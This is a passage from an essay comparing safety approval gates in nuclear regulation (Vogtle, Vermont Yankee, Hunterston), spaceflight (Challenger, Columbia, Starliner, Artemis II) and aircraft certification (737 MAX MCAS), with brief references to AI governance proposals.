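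Much of the drop seems to be bookkeeping. Entry 265 alone contains eleven acceptance criteria, on subjects from noise to valve positions. But the amendments also changed the content of some entries, and the company requested them when it knew which parts of the plant were causing problems. Counting entries can't show whether the gate became easier to pass. That would require reading the amendments, which are public.

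The licence had reached amendment 188 by July 2022, or about one every three weeks since 2012. A fair critic could cite that number as evidence that the licence changed too often for something fixed in advance, or that the company had to submit too many applications to the regulator while trying to finish a building.

### What the NRC checked for itself

NRC staff read every notice to judge whether the information in it supported the company's claim to have passed. Inspectors, who checked the work itself, targeted about 37% of the 398 entries, or roughly 147. The NRC chose most of these by estimating how much assurance it would get from inspecting each one. World Nuclear News overstated this when it reported that the NRC had independently verified all 398 entries.

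A closed entry could also reopen. If new information materially changed the basis for a pass, the company had to tell the NRC and show that the plant still met the criterion. This happened with three of Unit 3's entries.

The inspectors recorded 121 findings at Unit 3 and rated all but two, both about electrical cables, as having very low significance. In 2021 a special inspection found that the company had failed to keep safety cables the required distance from other cables (one inch inside the switchgear cabinets). Separation matters because a fault in one set of cables could damage the set that is supposed to take over. The company had also been slow to notice widespread defects in the supports that hold cables up in an earthquake. Its own review blamed project leaders for not fully applying the quality rules.

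The NRC did not tie either of these findings to a specific acceptance criterion. A special inspection therefore revealed the most serious construction faults on record at Unit 3, and a regulator that checked only the listed criteria might have learned of them later or not at all. The list also left out other requirements. Veil (2022), in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)*, told the NRC's commissioners that the company had to comply with the plant's operating limits and other licence conditions before loading fuel, but that the 52.103(g) finding did not verify this.

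The two units began commercial operation about seven years late, at a total cost of more than $30 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. The final gate added very little to the delay or the cost, since the NRC took days to open it. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017, and the builders had to redo a lot of work, including the cables. The indirect cost of documenting every entry and applying for every amendment is harder to estimate but may have been large.

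### Raising the power in steps

A company can only test some safety equipment while the reactor is running, so it has to load fuel before it has finished testing. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) gives the example of valves that have to shut off a high flow of steam. The guide recommends ordering the tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. It also recommends keeping power production low during testing, because running a reactor builds up radioactive waste products in the fuel, and a fault is easier to repair when there are fewer of them.

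The Vogtle reactors use a standard Westinghouse design, and the *AP1000 Design Control Document* lays out the startup sequence. Operators load the fuel, test the assembled core, bring the reactor to first criticality, and run tests below 5% power before going higher. A few tests are required only on the first plant or the first three plants of the design, partly because some of them put severe thermal strain on the equipment. The owner of a later plant must either repeat those tests or justify relying on the earlier results.

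Above 5% of full power, the company raises the power in a series of plateaus. The NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980), a procedure for its inspectors, says that at the 25% plateau the company should finish the tests due at that level and resolve any anomalies. It should then extrapolate the results, compare them with the plant's predicted performance, and decide whether it is "reasonable and prudent" to proceed to at least the next plateau.

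Suppose the designers predicted that the hottest part of the fuel would give off 3.0 kilowatts per foot at 25% power, and the instruments show 3.3. If the heat rises in proportion to power, it will be 6.6 at half power and 13.2 at full power. If the safety limit is 12.5, the reactor can go to 50%, but the engineers have to explain why the reading was higher than predicted before it goes to 100%. The 25% result was harmless in itself, but it was useful because someone had written down a prediction to compare it with.

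Under the 1980 procedure, the company authorises each increase in power. The inspector checks that the company evaluated the results properly, but the company does not need the NRC's approval to move to the next plateau. The NRC can still order a halt at any time, much as the FDA can hold a drug trial between phases.

At Vogtle Units 3 and 4, several problems came to light after the NRC had found that the units met every acceptance criterion. Southern Nuclear began loading Unit 3's fuel in October 2022, and in January 2023 it reported a vibrating pipe in the cooling system, which delayed startup. The reactor reached first criticality on 6 March, first supplied the grid around 1 April, and reached full power on 29 May. A faulty hydrogen seal in the generator then caused another delay, and commercial operation began on 31 July, four months later than planned when the NRC made its finding. Unit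 4 had a motor fault in a main coolant pump, and then a pipe vibration similar to Unit 3's, before it entered service in April 2024.

Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee, which started up in 2016 under the older two-licence system, climbed to full power in a similar way. Larson, in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*, described more than 40 tests, with pauses at 30%, 50% and 75% of full power. The operators shut down the reactor and the turbine to check whether the safety systems responded correctly. A transformer fire in the switchyard on 30 August halted testing for about a month, although it did not affect the unit's own systems. In the last test, the operators suddenly cut the load by half while the unit was at full power. The unit then had to run at full power for at least 20 days before entering commercial service.

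### Timed holds at Vermont Yankee

Extrapolation works for quantities that change smoothly. Vibration often doesn't change smoothly, because a pipe or panel may vibrate little at one steam flow and resonate at a slightly higher one. This became a problem when owners of older plants asked to run them above their original power.

According to the NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006), the largest power increases the agency had approved were 20%. An owner seeking such an increase must review the plant's original start-up tests, including all those done at 80% power or more, and either repeat each test or justify leaving it out.

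In March 2006 the NRC let Entergy, the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant, raise the reactor's heat output from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. The main worry was the steam dryer, a large metal structure at the top of the reactor that removes water droplets from steam on its way to the turbine. The dryers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois had suffered severe damage at raised power. A dryer is not a safety system, but broken pieces could interfere with safety equipment.

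The amended licence for Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station, issued with Ennis (2006), required Entergy to hold the reactor's power for 24 hours at 105%, 110% and 115% of the original level. During each hold, Entergy had to collect readings from 32 strain gauges on the steam pipes, inspect the plant and send the NRC an evaluation of the steam dryer. Entergy could not raise power further until 96 hours after the NRC's project manager confirmed receiving the evaluation.

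The licence condition let Entergy raise the power if the NRC said nothing further during the 96 hours. Proceeding was therefore the default, but the clock started only when a named official confirmed receipt of the evaluation, so sending it was not enough. The condition did not cover objections from NRC staff. Entergy made a separate formal commitment not to raise the power if the staff identified a safety concern. A company can change such a commitment more easily than its licence, though the NRC could also have issued an order.

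Entergy itself had proposed a licence condition for the dryer after discussions with NRC staff. The final version also set limits that required action without waiting for anyone's opinion. *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* (Manoly, 2006) describes two. The upper limit corresponded to a stress of 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi), at which the dryer's metal might eventually crack from fatigue, and Entergy had to reduce power if it reached that limit. At 80% of that stress, Entergy had to stop increasing power until an engineering evaluation justified continuing.

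Entergy began raising the power on 4 March. The next day, at 105%, readings from one steam pipe reached the lower limit. Entergy stayed at 105% for more than three weeks while it improved its instruments and its model of the dryer. The new analysis put the stress far below the fatigue limit, and Entergy used it to raise the limit on the pipe readings. On 31 March the NRC staff told the company that they did not object to an increase to 110%.

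Criteria written in advance are supposed to prevent people from changing a limit after reaching it. There was a reasonable case for the change here, because the fatigue limit stayed at 13,600 psi while the estimate of how much stress a given reading implied was revised. The new limit allowed stress of up to 9,866 psi at the dryer's weakest point, which is 27% below the fatigue limit. (Manoly's memo puts the margin at about 40%, which is roughly how far the fatigue limit lies above the stress.) The staff also compared the new limit with measurements from Quad Cities, but they were still reviewing the uncertainties in Entergy's new model when they let the power rise.

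The increase stopped again at 112.5%. On 21 April the NRC staff did not object to raising power to 115%, and four days later the agency approved the rest of the increase to 120%, according to a letter from the NRC (2006) to state legislators. The three planned holds would have taken about two weeks, but the process up to that approval took more than seven weeks. The staff gave an explicit answer at each of these points. The timer mattered less than the strain gauge limits, which twice stopped the increase before the NRC had to make a decision.

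Under another deadline in the licence, Entergy had to return the reactor to its original power if it had not resolved the remaining uncertainties about the dryer within 90 days of the amendment. Entergy would have lost the extra output by missing this deadline, whereas a drug company with accelerated approval can keep selling while its confirmatory trial runs late.

Opponents of the increase had less control over the timetable. Vermont's Department of Public Service and the New England Coalition, a campaign group, had won the right to a hearing in 2004. The NRC made the amendment effective before the hearings had finished, and its commissioners declined to suspend it. Legislators in neighbouring Massachusetts asked for an independent safety assessment. The NRC replied that its staff had already spent more than 11,000 hours on the review and 900 on an engineering inspection, which was substantial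 work but not the independent assessment the legislators had requested.

### British hold points

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can divide the construction and commissioning of a plant into stages and forbid the operator to start the next stage without its written consent. If ONR doesn't reply, the operator can't proceed. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, for example, EDF needed ONR's consent in 2018 to pour the concrete base for the first reactor. ONR can also require consent before a reactor restarts after a shutdown.

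ONR's specialists judge whether the operator's safety case is sound, instead of working through a fixed list like Vogtle's. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the next stage is safe and that the operator has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector can refuse consent over a problem that nobody listed ten years earlier, which answers part of the complaint about paperwork. But the operator can't be sure in advance what will be enough to get consent.

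Hunterston B in Scotland shows how the system works for an old plant. EDF shut down Reactor 3 for an inspection in March 2018 and found more cracks than it had expected in the graphite bricks of the core. The estimated number exceeded the limit in the existing safety case. As at Vermont Yankee, the operator then argued for a higher limit, which EDF did in a new safety case. At Hunterston the reactor stayed off for more than two years, until ONR allowed a restart in August 2020 for only about six months of operation.

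British critics blame this style of regulation for some of the cost of new plants. A government taskforce led by John Fingleton concluded in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power. It called for simpler regulation and less aversion to small risks.

### Deadlines for the regulator

The United States has put more pressure on its regulator. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions, including no more than 18 months for an application to build and operate a new reactor and 12 months for one to keep an existing reactor running. The order gave the agency nine months to propose a wholesale revision of its rules and 18 months, until November 2026, to make it final. It also required the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk.

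The order enforces its deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can charge an applicant, so the regulator loses income if it takes too long. A missed deadline does not license a reactor, because the law still requires the NRC to make its findings first. The fee cap therefore puts milder pressure on the NRC to finish than automatic approval would.

Supporters of the order argue that the NRC has considered the risks of building reactors but ignored the drawbacks of not building them. According to the order, only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and the agency charges by the hour for slow reviews. Supporters can also point to TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming. NRC staff finished the safety evaluation for its construction permit in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the 27 originally planned.

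Critics worry more about the agency's independence than about any particular deadline. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC when Vogtle Unit 3 received its finding. Hanson said the president had given no cause. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, warned that weakening the NRC would make a serious accident much more likely. That prediction is hard to test in a few years because serious accidents are rare under any system. But an official who can lose the job for being slow, or for no stated reason, is in a weaker position to refuse a licence.

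Another order from the same day lets some developers avoid the NRC at first. It created a pilot programme in which the Department of Energy authorises test reactors, with a goal of three reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. Supporters see this as a way to learn from real reactors sooner. But the department also promotes nuclear power, and Congress created the NRC in the 1970s because the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated it. In January 2026 the US broadcaster NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety orders for the programme without public notice, cutting hundreds of pages.

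A company that wants to sell electricity from a commercial plant generally still needs NRC approval. TerraPower is using the older two-step route, so even with its construction permit it needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel.

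## Readiness reviews, launch limits and waivers in spaceflight

NASA, the US space agency, puts most of its hold points before liftoff because nobody can shut down solid-fuel boosters once they ignite. A reactor, by contrast, can stay at 25% power while engineers study an odd reading.

### From the readiness review to liftoff

The flight readiness review is a meeting at which managers decide whether the rocket, spacecraft and ground systems are ready. For the space shuttle, it took place about two weeks before launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss of a shuttle in 1986, described four levels of review. Contractors certified in writing that their own hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's field centres reviewed those certificates, then the programme manager in Houston reviewed the whole vehicle, and finally a senior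 official at headquarters chaired the flight readiness review. If someone at a lower level left out a fault, senior managers had little chance of hearing about it.

A mission management team takes over for the final days before launch. The shuttle's team took responsibility 48 hours ahead and met the day before launch to close out unfinished work, discuss new faults and review the weather.

On launch day, the weather and the hardware must be within written limits called launch commit criteria. NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* gives the weather limits for the mission that sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The rocket could not launch through rain, and the limit on peak winds was 29 knots near the ground and 39 knots higher up. Nor could it launch if the temperature at two set heights stayed above 94.5°F (35°C) for 30 consecutive minutes. The lower temperature limit was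 between 38°F and 49°F (3°C to 9°C), depending on wind and humidity. If the weather team saw a hazard that wasn't on the list, it had to tell the launch director, who would decide whether to launch.

The launch director also polls the team, asking each station for a "go" or a "no-go". One no-go holds the rocket. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who says no-go doesn't have to win an argument first. For Artemis II, the clock stopped automatically ten minutes before liftoff, and the director held the poll during that planned hold. This is a default halt, since the clock stays stopped until the team agrees to restart it.

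After the poll, the default changes to continuing the countdown. Computers run the last ten minutes unless a check fails or a person stops the clock. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) sets out what the team could do after a stop.

| Time left when the clock stops | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Hold for as long as the day's launch window allows |
| Between 6 minutes and 1 minute 30 seconds | Hold for up to 3 minutes, or go back to 10 minutes |
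| Less than 1 minute 30 seconds, before the automated launch sequencer takes over | Go back to 10 minutes, if enough of the window remains |
| After the sequencer takes over, at about 30 seconds | Give up for the day |

Under the last rule, a faulty sensor can delay a launch by a day, but nobody has to decide in a few seconds whether a problem is serious.

Two faults came up that afternoon. Engineers could not be sure of their link to the system that destroys the rocket if it veers off course. This would have meant a no-go, but they devised a test and confirmed that the link worked. Then a battery in the crew's escape system showed an unexpected temperature. Newsday reported that the countdown could not pass the six-minute mark until NASA was confident in the batteries. Even with a numerical limit, engineers had to decide whether to believe the reading. They concluded that the sensor was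 probably wrong, and the rocket lifted off 11 minutes after the window opened.

### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each was a stack of segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas in. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger was due to launch, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C). Thiokol's engineers worried that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joints too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

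On a teleconference that evening, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings would be colder than 53°F (12°C). That was the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and on that flight black soot had got past the first seal. Someone on the line replied that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly could not quantify his concern, and said he and a colleague had been trying to get the data since October.

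Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, objected that no launch commit criterion existed for joint temperature. He said Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the shuttle might now have to wait until April.

Mulloy was partly right, because a gate works best when people set its criteria in advance. But the usual danger is that they will later loosen a rule, and Thiokol wanted to add one. Criteria set in advance can only cover dangers somebody has thought of. The 24 flights were also weaker evidence than they sound. If every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 8% of the time.

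George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by standing by that recommendation.

Instead, the company's team asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said this had to be a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided in favour of launching. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him and that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

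Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company couldn't. The engineers had the same evidence throughout, but once Thiokol had to prove that cold seals were dangerous rather than safe, the lack of data was no longer a reason to stop the launch.

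The engineers had more evidence than they used. Of the 24 earlier flights, four had launched with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or below, and all four had some heat damage or soot at the seals. Only three of the 20 warmer flights did. The discussion that night was mostly about the damaged flights, but the temperatures show a pattern only when the undamaged flights are included. If temperature had no effect, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300 (there are 10,626 ways to choose four flights out of 24, and 35 ways to choose four out of the seven). This calculation was made in hindsight, and four cold flights can't show what would happen at a much lower temperature, but it would have been hard to look at it and conclude that temperature didn't matter.

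The officials who made the final decision did not know about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, testified that he chose not to take the matter to the next level. The officials also did not fully understand a warning from Rockwell, another contractor, about ice on the launch pad. At liftoff the air was about 36°F (2°C), above the shuttle's general limit of 31°F. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

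### Six waivers that nobody counted

The shuttle programme already had a gate for this problem. In July 1985, engineers examined a booster from an earlier flight and found that the first seal in a nozzle joint had failed and that hot gas had eroded the second. The booster project then imposed a launch constraint, which formally bars flights until somebody resolves the problem or waives the constraint.

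Mulloy was responsible for the constraint, and he waived it for each of the next six flights, the last in January 1986. He did so because his office believed that the seals had ample margin even with some erosion, as long as workers tested each joint for leaks at a high enough pressure.

Neither the programme manager in Houston nor the headquarters official who chaired the readiness review knew about the constraint or any of the six waivers. Mulloy told the commission that he had informed everyone and that the records would prove it. The commission found no mention of the O-rings in several inches of readiness paperwork for Challenger. NASA had followed its review procedure correctly at every level, but the reviews left out the most important fact about the boosters.

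### Normalised deviance

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint's flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain how competent people could do this, and called the process the normalisation of deviance.

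The designers had expected no erosion of the seals. When some appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied it, concluded that the seal still had margin, wrote down their reasons and flew again. The next flights went well, so they came to treat some erosion as normal. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Each step was small and followed the rules. Vaughan argued that the managers had come to believe the joint was safe enough, partly because they had called it safe many times before, and that they were not knowingly risking lives to keep to a schedule.

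Vaughan's critics reply that this excuses the managers too easily. Boisjoly had warned Thiokol in writing in July 1985 that a joint failure could kill a crew, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan answered that NASA's engineering culture required numbers, and that on the night before the launch the managers discounted Boisjoly's photographs and observations as they would have discounted anyone's.

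Vaughan's account fits the six waivers better than the teleconference. Lund testified that the roles switched that evening in a way he had never known before, so the failure then was a break with normal practice.

### Columbia's foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's large fuel tank. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the orbiter, which carried the crew, but pieces of foam came off anyway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. Crews kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

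In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off near the front of a space shuttle's fuel tank and struck a booster. At the next flight's readiness review, managers accepted an argument that it was safe to fly. Managers also let the deadline for studying the problem slip until after Columbia's planned return. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds into the flight, foam from the same part of its tank hit its left wing.

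Engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras, but mission managers did not pursue the requests. The board observed that the engineers had to show that the situation was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and the seven astronauts died. The board's report compared the accident at length with Challenger. Vaughan worked on the report, so its agreement with her is not independent support, but the history of the foam resembles that of the O-rings regardless of who wrote the report.

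### Starliner went up with a crew and came back without one

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It flew without a crew in 2019 and 2022, and thrusters failed both times. The Space Review's *We failed them*, which quotes NASA's later investigation at length, recounts that tests before the first flight had shown the thrusters could get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted this risk for the first crewed flight without resolving the heat problem.

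Another gap was that the propulsion system could not bring the capsule out of orbit after two failures, although it was supposed to. According to SpaceQ, a space news site, the flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched aboard Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a stay of about a week on the International Space Station. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The team recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. The investigators praised the decision to continue because backing away could have made things worse.

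NASA and Boeing then spent the summer testing thrusters in orbit and on the ground. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home safely. NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave, and this time the agency treated that uncertainty as a reason not to go ahead. On 24 August, after all the NASA organisations polled had favoured an empty return, the agency announced that Starliner would come back without the crew.

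NASA's decision to return Starliner without its crew was right on the evidence, and the return flight further supported it. A different thruster failed in the part of the capsule that carries the crew, leaving only one to control that axis. If that one had failed too, anyone on board would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

NASA published the investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators interviewed 66 people and named three root causes:

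- NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the programme and never learned enough about the capsule.
- Boeing's systems engineering had let the thrusters operate outside their qualified range.
- The programme wanted two working crew capsules, and accepted more risk to get them.

NASA acknowledged that its goal of having two companies able to fly crews had influenced engineering decisions, especially during and just after the Starliner mission, which suggests that wanting an alternative can make it harder to withhold approval. Once an alternative exists, the decision is easier. Returning Starliner empty was only practical because a second company could fetch the crew.

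Some staff also felt that Boeing should have had to show the capsule was safe, instead of NASA having to show it was unsafe. The Space Review describes meetings with shouting and no published agenda, which people attended in case the big decision came up. The schedule may also have worn them down. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. A team so often close to launch has little time for a long investigation, and experiments suggest that people find it harder to abandon a project they have already invested heavily in.

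### Artemis II and its heat shield

Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis Moon missions, first flew around the Moon without a crew in November 2022. It landed safely, but charred material had broken away from its heat shield in more than 100 places. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, treats this as a significant risk to the next crew.

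NASA traced the cracking to Orion's re-entry, in which the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, skipped out and came in again. Between the dips, heating slowed but gas kept forming inside the heat shield. The material was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. NASA had tested for this manoeuvre before the flight, but at much higher heating rates. Those rates charred the material quickly and made it porous, so the tests missed a fault that appeared under milder conditions. After the flight, engineers ran 121 heat tests and reproduced the cracking.

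The shield for Artemis II was already on the spacecraft. NASA decided to keep it, change the re-entry path, and make more porous shields for later missions. A review team under Paul Hill, a former NASA flight director, spent three months on the investigation and agreed with the agency about the cause.

A CNN article carried by AccuWeather counted Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, among those who thought the mission was safe, though he called the Artemis II shield a "deviant heat shield". Others were more worried. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, a critic complains that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026 by declaring the decision to fly final. The critic had expected to argue the technical case but did not get to. NASA may have heard the objections earlier, but a meeting held after the decision can only explain it.

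The flight readiness review took place over two days in March. According to KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026), a senior official asked for concerns, and the managers sat quietly for a while to give people time to speak. Nobody dissented. Pausing is better than moving straight on, though silence is weak evidence of agreement if people believe the matter is settled. The four astronauts joined by video and particularly wanted to hear about the heat shield.

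Managers declined to estimate the odds of losing the crew. Wattles, in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*, notes that NASA had published such figures for the shuttle, and before the first Artemis flight had put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that one previous flight of the rocket provided too little data. That is statistically reasonable, but without a number it is hard to say what level of risk the reviewers had accepted, or what result would have led them to refuse.

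The review's "go" was also conditional on finishing the remaining work (NASA, *Artemis*, 2026). The management team met again two days before launch and gave another "go" (SpacePolicyOnline, *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting*, 2026). There was one more gate after liftoff, while Orion was orbiting the Earth and the crew could still get home fairly quickly. The team polled again before the engine burn that sent Orion to the Moon (NASA, *Artemis II Flight Day 2*, 2026).

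Orion splashed down on 10 April. In October, NASA (2026) reported that detailed analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. Lausson (2026), in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, reports nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on the first flight. NASA had explained the earlier damage and predicted that a different re-entry would reduce it, and NASA (2026) found the shield's condition consistent with the ground tests. This is better evidence than the safe return alone, since the shuttle also returned safely 24 times with a bad joint.

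### What makes a waiver sound

Spaceflight needs waivers. The Columbia board counted 4,222 shuttle components whose failure, along with that of any backup, could destroy the vehicle, and 3,233 of them had waivers. Grounding the shuttle until NASA had redesigned all 3,233 would have ended the programme. But more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

An expiry date would have forced a review, but it is not enough on its own. Mulloy's O-ring waivers each covered only one flight, and he renewed the permission six times. A waiver also needs a written reason specific enough to stop applying when circumstances change, and an approver who does not run the project. The approver should see how many times the same rule has been waived before.

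Suppose that Mulloy had needed the approval of an engineer at another NASA centre to fly Challenger. He writes that the seals have margin despite the erosion. The engineer asks for his evidence, which is 24 flights with seals no colder than 53°F. She approves the waiver for one flight at 53°F or above, and notes that it is the seventh in a row. When the forecast drops into the twenties, the waiver no longer applies. The launch is then off unless someone makes a new case that it is safe, so Thiokol doesn't have to prove that the cold is dangerous. The engineer may also ask why a problem serious enough to ground the shuttle has needed seven exceptions in six months.

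The heat shield decision had several of these features, whatever NASA officially called it. NASA gave a detailed reason, had outsiders check its diagnosis, and planned to stop using the old design. But NASA made the final decision itself. Hill's team had endorsed NASA's account of the cause, and that endorsement did not give the team authority to stop the flight.

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended moving authority over waivers from the shuttle programme to an independent engineering authority with its own funding. NASA set up separate technical authorities in the following years. But an outside approver may know less about the hardware, and one with thousands of waivers to read will start to skim. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record of who challenged a decision and who made it, naming any official who overrides a warning. They would also count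 how many decisions changed after a challenge, which none of the six waivers before Challenger did.

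## Aircraft certification and checks delegated to the manufacturer

An outside approver needs enough expertise to judge the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Flying has become very safe under this arrangement, but the arrangement also contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

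### From the first rules to the finished aircraft

A manufacturer and the FAA first agree on a certification basis, the list of safety rules that the design must meet. For a new airliner, these are mostly the rules in force on the date of the application, plus special conditions for features that the rules do not cover. For a new version of an old aircraft, many of the older rules can still apply to unchanged parts. Boeing certified the MAX this way, as an amendment to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967.

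The company and the FAA then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the company will show that it meets each rule. For example, the company might bend a wing until it breaks, calculate the effects of a lightning strike, or stall the aircraft in flight.

The company needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype. This allows test flights but no paying passengers. The company uses these flights to find and fix faults, but they generally don't count towards certification. Tests that do count require a type inspection authorisation, which the FAA issues once it considers the design mature enough. FAA pilots and engineers then come aboard for many of the flights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) includes experimental aircraft among its precedents for governing AI systems that developers use internally.

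If the design passes, the FAA issues a type certificate. Once the FAA is satisfied that the factory can make each aircraft match the approved design, it issues a production certificate, which allows the company to build copies. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. A company with the power to issue that last certificate is not approving the design again, as the aviation magazine Airways points out. At each step, the company has to wait until it has permission.

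### One failure in a billion hours

The more harm a failure could do, the rarer the company has to show it will be.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

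The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted such faults to cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours in new designs. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the risk equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites this target for flight controls and calls for regulators to set numerical limits for AI too.

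No company can run enough test flights to show that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. So engineers have to calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts.

Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. A system that acts on that one sensor meets the limit for a major failure but not for a catastrophic one. If the system acts only when two sensors agree, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion. But if one fault in 100 affects both sensors, perhaps because the same mechanic set them up wrongly, the probability is about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic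 failure. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. The class that engineers choose at the start therefore affects how many sensors the system needs and how independent they must be.

### How the 737 MAX software changed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In its original form, MCAS worked only in sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees.

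In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. A slow approach to a stall doesn't produce high g-force, so the engineers stopped requiring it for activation, which left one angle-of-attack sensor to trigger the system. They also raised the limit on each tail movement to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor reading was still high, MCAS could act again. Two activations could bring the tail close to the end of its travel.

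Boeing had classed a false activation in normal flight as major, which allowed it to rely on one sensor, and it kept that classification after the change. The assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

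Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under aviation's main software standard. This can be true despite the MAX crashes because MCAS worked as specified. The mistakes were in the specification and the hazard assessment, so checking the code against its requirements could not reveal them.

### What the reviewers and the FAA knew

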